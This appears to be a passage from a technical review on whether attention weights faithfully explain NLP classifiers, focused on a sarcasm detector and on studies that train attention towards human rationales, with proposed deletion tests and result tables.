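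*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested whether the attention weights that fake-speech detectors gave to different cues matched the effect of intervening on those cues. The correlation was 0.62 for physical access attacks, in which someone replays a recording. For logical access attacks, which use computer-generated or converted speech, it was −0.28 and not statistically significant. Some cues in the logical access setting consistently received attention even though removing their part of the network lowered the error rate.

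The attention maps were stable in both settings, so stability across training runs, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used as a baseline, is not by itself evidence of faithfulness. Unstable weights are a reason for caution, but a network can also give high weight to the same unhelpful part of the text in every run.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It examined why a model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. As the model chose the next word, its average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Anyone who looked only at these averages could not have told failure from success, although averaging over many attention mechanisms could have hidden differences in a few of them. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal and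 not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

A heavily weighted sentence can have a score close to the average even when the model computes its output through its attention weights, as the sarcasm classifier does. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) tries to solve this problem by adding a penalty during training that concentrates attention on particular blocks of text. It claims that this leaves "no gap between explanation and mechanism" because the model computes its output through those weights, but that reason does not rule out the problem.

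Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two. One counts an explanation as faithful if the model's computation runs through it, and the other if removing it lowers the model's score. The paper argues that an explanation such as a heatmap does not by itself determine what is being claimed about the model, so researchers have to specify a claim that suits their purpose. In the three-sentence example, sentence 1 meets the first standard because 60% of the summary comes from its state, but it fails the second because removing it raises the score.

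### How to test the sarcasm classifier

Ghosh and colleagues published their code, and the network is small, so this kind of test would be easy to run. The 468 test pairs from the Internet Argument Corpus have about 6.7 sentences each, so deleting each sentence in turn would require roughly 3,100 runs of a trained classifier. That would take minutes on an ordinary computer.

1. *State the claim.* A testable version is: "Of all the sentences in the reply, deleting the one with the highest weight lowers the probability of the predicted label the most." A random choice would satisfy this in one post out of $n$ for posts with $n$ sentences. The prior turn needs its own version.

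2. *Check that attention is needed.* Train the classifier at least ten times with learned weights and ten times with equal weights. If the two versions score about the same, there is little reason to interpret the weights.

3. *Measure how similar the states are.* Compute conicity for each post and compare it with $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a single final layer, one can go further and calculate every sentence score directly. Posts in which all the scores fall on the same side of the threshold cannot change their label under any weights, so they should be counted separately.

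4. *Erase in both ways.* Set each sentence's weight to 0 and renormalize, then delete the sentence from the text and run the classifier again. If zeroing the weight of the top sentence has a large effect but deleting its words does not, the state was important because of something it carried from earlier sentences. For every removal, record the change in log-odds and whether the label changed. Keeping each sentence alone gives its sufficiency.

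5. *Compare with other ways of choosing a sentence.* These should include gradient×input, a random sentence, the last sentence and the longest one. Long sentences matter because deleting more words may have a larger effect whatever they say.

6. *Allow for unfamiliar texts.* Retrain the classifier on posts from which a random sentence is sometimes missing, then repeat the deletions. If the results change a great deal, the original effects came partly from the shortened posts being unlike the training data.

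7. *Swap the replies.* Pair each prior turn with a different reply and delete its sentences again. In the published design, the two turns contribute separately, so the change in log-odds should be exactly the same as before. Any difference would mean that the code departs from the printed equations.

8. *Bring in the human choices.* On the 160 pairs from the second experiment, also delete the sentence that most workers chose. Where it is the top-weighted sentence too, a large drop in the probability of sarcasm would mean that the classifier used the sentence people pointed to. If nothing happens, the match was plausible but told the developer nothing about the decision. Where the two differ, deleting each in turn shows which of them the classifier relied on more.

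As with the match rates, the results should be reported separately for sarcastic posts that the classifier detected and those it missed. Steps 1 to 7 need no annotations, so they can use the whole test set, which would make the estimates more precise. If removing the top sentence changed the label in 16 of only 160 posts, the 95% interval would run from 6 to 16%, wide enough to include every rate that Serrano and Smith found.

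## Training the weights towards human choices

The sarcasm classifier learned only from labels on whole posts, so nothing in its training rewarded attention weights that match people's choices. Researchers can change this by penalizing weights that differ from those choices, as well as wrong labels. Agreement with people usually rises, but high agreement is then weaker evidence of what the classifier uses.

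### A second term in the loss

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures its errors. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues added a term for the attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the penalty on the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1. They originally published the paper at a language-processing conference in 2023, and the preprint dates from January 2025.

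They compared three penalties in classifiers that read with a bidirectional LSTM and attend to words. The simplest is the entropy of the weights over a text of $n$ words:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log_n \alpha_j$$

Entropy is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one word has all the weight, so this penalty concentrates the weights. For four sentences with weights of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.90. Raising one weight to 0.97 and lowering the others to 0.01 would reduce it to 0.12, no matter which sentence had the largest weight. The penalty contains no information about people's choices, so it can help only if the network already tends to favor the right words.

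Supervision by human rationales uses the words that annotators marked, with $r_j = 1$ for a marked word and 0 for any other. Supervising the softmax weights directly did not work in these experiments. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues instead passed each word's score $e_j$ through the sigmoid function, $\beta_j = \sigma(e_j)$, and measured the overlap with the marks:

$$J = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j r_j}{\sum_j \beta_j + \sum_j r_j - \sum_j \beta_j r_j}$$

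The paper measures agreement with $J$ because people mark few words, and the unmarked words would dominate a more common loss. It gives the penalty as $J$, but $J$ rises with agreement, so the penalty should be $1 - J$.

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and people marked the second. The sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which gives an overlap of 0.31. Scores of −2, 3 and −2 would raise the overlap to 0.77. But adding 10 to each of the original scores would raise it to 0.33 and leave the softmax weights unchanged, so the penalty can fall a little without changing the heatmap.

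The third penalty replaces human marks with a rule based on parts of speech, which gives a target weight $t_j$ only to nouns, verbs and adjectives, excluding very common words. For pairs of sentences, the target depends on the word's similarity to those in the other sentence. For single texts, it depends on how often annotators marked the word in the dataset, so this version still needs human annotations. The penalty is the KL divergence, $\sum_j t_j \log(t_j/\alpha_j)$.

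### Gains in agreement and losses in accuracy

The experiments used e-SNLI, HateXplain and the restaurant reviews that Sen and colleagues had annotated. HateXplain is a collection of social media posts that annotators labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. They also marked the words that justified their label.

| Dataset | Training texts | Entropy penalty | Human rationales | Part-of-speech rule |
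|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 pairs | Higher agreement, but accuracy soon fell | Higher agreement, some loss of accuracy | Higher agreement |
| HateXplain | 15,383 posts | Higher agreement | Higher agreement | Little effect |
| Restaurant reviews | 2,436 reviews | Higher agreement in one comparison, no gain in another | Higher agreement | Higher agreement, sometimes above human supervision |

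Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues give most results as curves, with few exact figures. With the entropy penalty at $\lambda = 0.06$, the F-score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. One example pairs a premise describing two children lying on a rug among wooden bricks with the hypothesis "Two children are on a rug". With the same penalty, nearly all the attention weight fell on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis.

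Human supervision reduced accuracy on e-SNLI, which the paper attributes to the annotation instructions. Annotators did not highlight words that the two sentences shared, although a network may need those words to detect that one sentence implies the other. Agreement with the human choices stopped rising beyond about $\lambda = 0.06$.

The rule's agreement with people limits how far it can improve the weights. The AUPRC of the trained weights approached the rule's own score, which was 0.65 on the restaurant reviews and 0.52 on HateXplain. A list of frequently marked words works well for reviews, where "delicious" is nearly always praise, but less well for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

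*Filtering and regularization to improve the plausibility of attention weights in NLI* (2022), an earlier paper by three members of the group, found that part-of-speech masks and concentrated weights also gave more plausible explanations than saliency maps. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues compared networks with one, three and five bidirectional LSTM layers. Adding layers improved classification but reduced agreement with human choices under all three penalties, and depth mattered more than the choice of penalty. They suggest that deeper layers keep the information needed for classification but lose the differences between words that attention depends on. This is consistent with the high similarity between LSTM states that Mohankumar and colleagues measured. The sarcasm classifier has only one recurrent layer per turn, so it should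 be easier to supervise than a deep network.

### Hate speech detection with aligned attention

Preliminary experiments by Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues suggested that they were unlikely to find a single layer or attention mechanism (head) with plausible weights in BERT-like Transformers. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single head in the eighth layer of BERT to have plausible weights by penalizing the squared difference between its weights and the majority's marks. They applied the penalty only to hateful or offensive posts with marked words.

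The table compares their model with networks that Mathew and colleagues trained on HateXplain in 2021, some of which were also guided by human rationales. LIME explains a classifier's output by hiding random parts of the text and fitting a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. It does not use the attention weights, so it provides a separate check on guided networks.

| Network | F1, labels | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Sufficiency, attention |
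|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.650 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent, guided | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.685 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.674 | 0.778 | 0.747 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, guided by Mathew and colleagues | 0.687 | 0.626 | 0.722 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, guided by Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.682 | 0.753 | Not given | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The rows for recurrent models are the closest match to the sarcasm case. Guidance raised the attention's agreement with people by almost 0.20, while LIME's agreement rose by 0.035. Comprehensiveness barely changed, meaning that removing the highlighted words affected the output about as much as before.

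Eilertsen and colleagues measured both agreement with human choices and faithfulness. Their IoU F1, which measures agreement, was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for BERT trained on labels only and 0.222 for the guided recurrent network. Compared with BERT trained on labels only, sufficiency improved (lower is better), but comprehensiveness was slightly worse (higher is better). They describe the explanations as more faithful in the abstract, but only the sufficiency result supports this. Some of the difference could also come from the separate training set-ups.

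On a set of 7,000 Portuguese posts, the guided attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.454. LIME reached 0.909 on a model of the same type that another team had trained.

Guidance worked about equally well in any head of layers 6 to 11. As its strength increased from 0 to 100, the correlation between the weights and human marks rose from −0.08 to 0.65, but the F1 score for the labels stayed between 0.669 and 0.694. If nearly any head can learn the human pattern with so little effect on classification, the pattern may have little to do with how the model chooses a label.

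One example is the post "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". The highest weights were on "you", "go" and "back" without guidance, but moved to "hate" and "all", which annotators had marked, with guidance. A reader could reasonably think "go back" is the hostile part, and the weights alone don't show which words determined the label.

### Clinical reports and the value of a rationale

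*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of rationales. Its Transformers classified 128,649 pathology reports by where in the body the cancer began, out of 69 sites. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages, averaging about 14 words, that justified the diagnosis. Metzner and colleagues added these passages to the training data as separate short documents, because using them to guide attention had worked less well in preliminary tests.

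| Training data | Accuracy | F1, averaged over cancer sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports plus 96,679 rationales | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports plus 96,679 other reports | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Rationales only | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports with the rationales removed | 0.900 | 0.579 |

They also measured how much the words with the highest attention overlapped with the specialists' passages in 2,446 test reports. Training on reports and rationales together gave the highest overlap. Extra reports gave similar overlap for attention over words but lower overlap for attention over phrases. Overlap was higher when the prediction was correct, as in the reading-comprehension study by Sood and colleagues.

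The model trained on reports without the highlighted passages was as accurate as the one trained on full reports, and its attention overlapped with the specialists' passages about as much. The specialists had therefore marked good evidence, but the model could learn to classify reports without it. Metzner and colleagues computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the specialists' passages but not for the words with the highest attention, so they measured whether the attention weights agreed with the specialists, but not whether the weights were faithful.

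One way to choose rationales for training is to keep only those that are sufficient, where the model gives nearly the same answer from the marked words alone. When Metzner and colleagues filtered the passages this way, the results were inconsistent. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested the idea on 14 tasks with four small Transformers, guiding the attention in the last layer. Average performance improved on six to eight tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained most in detecting arguments on topics absent from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

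Sufficiency did not reliably predict these gains. For BERT, the correlation across six datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from statistically significant. Within datasets, predictions were often better on texts where the marked words alone were less sufficient. On the task where guidance helped BERT most, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the least sufficient marked words than on the tenth with the most sufficient.

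Part of that gap may arise because the formula measures a drop in probability. If the label is the correct one, as in the paper's illustration, the drop can be large only when the model already gives that label a high probability on the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the marked words interact with their context and is a poor guide to which rationales to train on. They measured the sufficiency of the human rationales, but not how faithful the guided attention was or how well it agreed with people.

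### A match that training has produced

When a classifier trained only on labels gives its highest attention weight to the sentence people chose, the match at least shows where that classifier puts its weight without training on human choices. Once the weights have been trained on those choices, a match mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show where the classifier would otherwise have put the weight, and agreement can rise without any change in what drives the decision.

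Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with a Transformer that classifies film reviews by sentiment. They trained its top-layer attention towards human rationales, then checked the model with explanation methods not used in training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers. They also guided rollout, a method that combines attention weights across layers. The agreement scores below are areas under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance.

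| Training | Agreement, top-layer attention | Agreement, rollout | Agreement, DecompX | F1, same dataset | F1, another set of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Top-layer attention guided strictly | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
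| Rollout guided strictly | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Guiding the top layer more than doubled its agreement with people, but agreement measured with DecompX, an explanation method, did not change. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model lowered the penalty by changing its top layer, while the lower layers continued to use other words. Agreement measured with ALTI, another explanation method, rose modestly from 59.0 to 64.5, so the change may not have been entirely superficial.

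The sarcasm classifier has no lower attention layers, but its LSTM can get around the penalty in a similar way. In the invented post about parking charges, the label depended on "council" in sentence 1, while people chose the mock praise in sentence 2. If supervision moved 90% of the weight to sentence 2, the LSTM could carry more information about "council" into the state for that sentence, where the final layer could use it. The weights would then match people's choice, but the label would still depend on "council". Applying attention directly to the averaged word vectors would prevent this.

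### When supervision changes what the model uses

Supervision can change more than a single layer. When Ferreira and colleagues required the rollout penalty to stay close to its minimum, agreement rose for every explanation method they tried, and the DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9. The rollout penalty covers the whole computation, so it is harder to satisfy by changing only one layer. However, the model's F1 score fell by about three points on its own dataset and 1.4 on the other film reviews. The evidence comes from one Transformer and one task, and DecompX only estimates what the model uses.

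Better classification does not prove that a model relies more on the marked words either. The version with guided top-layer attention improved by two points on the other film reviews, although DecompX showed no greater reliance on those words. The 14% gain that Kamp and colleagues found for BERT could likewise come from some other effect of the penalty.

Another approach is to hide the words outside the rationale from the network that chooses the label. In the classifier for disaster tweets by Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, one network predicts the rationale, and a second chooses the label from a version of the tweet in which asterisks replace all the other words. Performance fell by 51% without the predicted rationales. The second network must use the words it receives, but the first has read the whole tweet and also learned to predict the label. Its selection of words could therefore pass on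 information that the words themselves don't contain.

The most direct measurement for a supervised sarcasm classifier would be to delete the human-chosen sentence, record the drop in the label's probability, and do the same for each of the other sentences. Repeating this on a classifier trained only on labels would provide a comparison. The figures below are invented.

| Classifier | Top-1 match | Drop without the chosen sentence | Drop without another sentence |
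|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 25% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Guided, same basis for decisions | 80% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Guided, new basis for decisions | 80% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Deleting a sentence can distinguish the two guided classifiers where the match rate cannot, provided the same sentence is deleted for both. Comprehensiveness usually removes whatever each model ranks highest, so two models can differ simply because different words were removed. Training a control towards randomly chosen sentences would also help. If the control labels posts as well as the guided classifier does, the benefit does not come from human judgment.

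### Explanations in recent sarcasm detectors

Several recent sarcasm detectors offer other kinds of explanation. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) explains a decision by showing the training sentences closest to the patterns its model learned. A reader can judge whether those sentences are relevant, but the sentences do not show which part of the new post mattered to the decision.

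*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) uses language-model agents to score properties such as the literal meaning of a text and what social norms would lead one to expect. A regression combines the scores into a decision. To evaluate these explanations, the paper compares scores between correct and incorrect predictions, inspects the regression weights and discusses individual cases. These checks describe how the system combines its signals but don't test whether people would point to the same cues.

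*Nek Minit* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with people. Language models wrote explanations of sarcasm, and two of the paper's authors wrote their own for 150 Australian and 150 Indian English texts. Only one person wrote each set, so the data can't be used to measure how far two people would agree. Written explanations can also include knowledge that isn't in the text, such as the meaning of local slang, but sentence weights cannot. Similarity to a human explanation would still be evidence only of plausibility.

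For language models more generally, Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues that compared scores tracing a model's output to its input words with explanations the model generated when prompted. The scores were more faithful and agreed better with human rationales.

### Supervising the sentence choices

Ghosh and colleagues collected trigger choices for 185 pairs of posts, and choices of the sarcastic sentence for 160 of those pairs. The smallest training set that Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues used had 2,436 reviews, more than ten times as many. The 85 pairs from the Internet Argument Corpus are also in the test set, so anyone who trained on them would have to remove them from it.

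With so little data, the penalty should apply only to annotated posts, while every post contributes to the classification loss. The vote shares $q_j$ can serve as targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,a \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{\alpha_j}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for an annotated post and 0 otherwise, and sentences without votes add nothing to the sum. The gradient of the divergence with respect to a sentence's score is $\alpha_j - q_j$. In the invented post used to compare the metrics, the weights were 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the vote shares were 0.125, 0.50, 0.375 and 0, so the gradients are 0.275, −0.15, −0.225 and 0.10. The penalty would therefore lower the score of sentence 1 the most and raise the score of sentence 3 the most.

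Kamp and colleagues' work on HateXplain gives some support to keeping all the votes. Guidance mostly helped more when the rationale included every word any annotator marked than when it included only the words all annotators marked.

Supervision on triggers also requires changing the classifier, because the published design computes the prior turn's weights without using the reply. If the query came from the reply, as in Rocktäschel and colleagues' work on entailment, the same post could have different target weights for different replies.

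Penalties that need few or no annotations are less promising here. An entropy penalty would add weight to the sentence that already has the most, but that sentence matched people's choice of the sarcastic sentence in only 13 to 25% of replies. A rule based on sarcasm markers would shift weight towards sentences such as "lol", when annotators may instead choose the mocking sentence next to them.

A large language model could choose sentences for thousands of training posts. *Think Twice Before You Judge* (2025) uses machine-written rationales to detect sarcasm in posts with images. It treats the rationales as noisy, so its detector learns how much to rely on them and how much on the post itself. Before training on a language model's choices, a researcher should compare them with the 160 human choices and check how often the model picks a sentence that received no votes.

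One could evaluate supervision with the human choices by five-fold cross-validation on the existing 160 pairs, keeping posts from the same discussion in the same fold. Each classifier would learn from only about 128 annotated replies, so the results would vary from run to run. Metzner and colleagues also had discouraging results with small numbers of rationales. Overall performance generally fell when they added 100, 500 or 1,000 for ten common cancer sites.

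New annotations would be a better use of money. The training set of the Internet Argument Corpus has nearly 1,900 sarcastic posts, and five judgments on each of 1,000 of them would cost $350 before fees at Ghosh and colleagues' rate. This would also leave the test set intact. But if the main aim is a more accurate sarcasm detector, the clinical results suggest that the money would be better spent on labeling additional posts.
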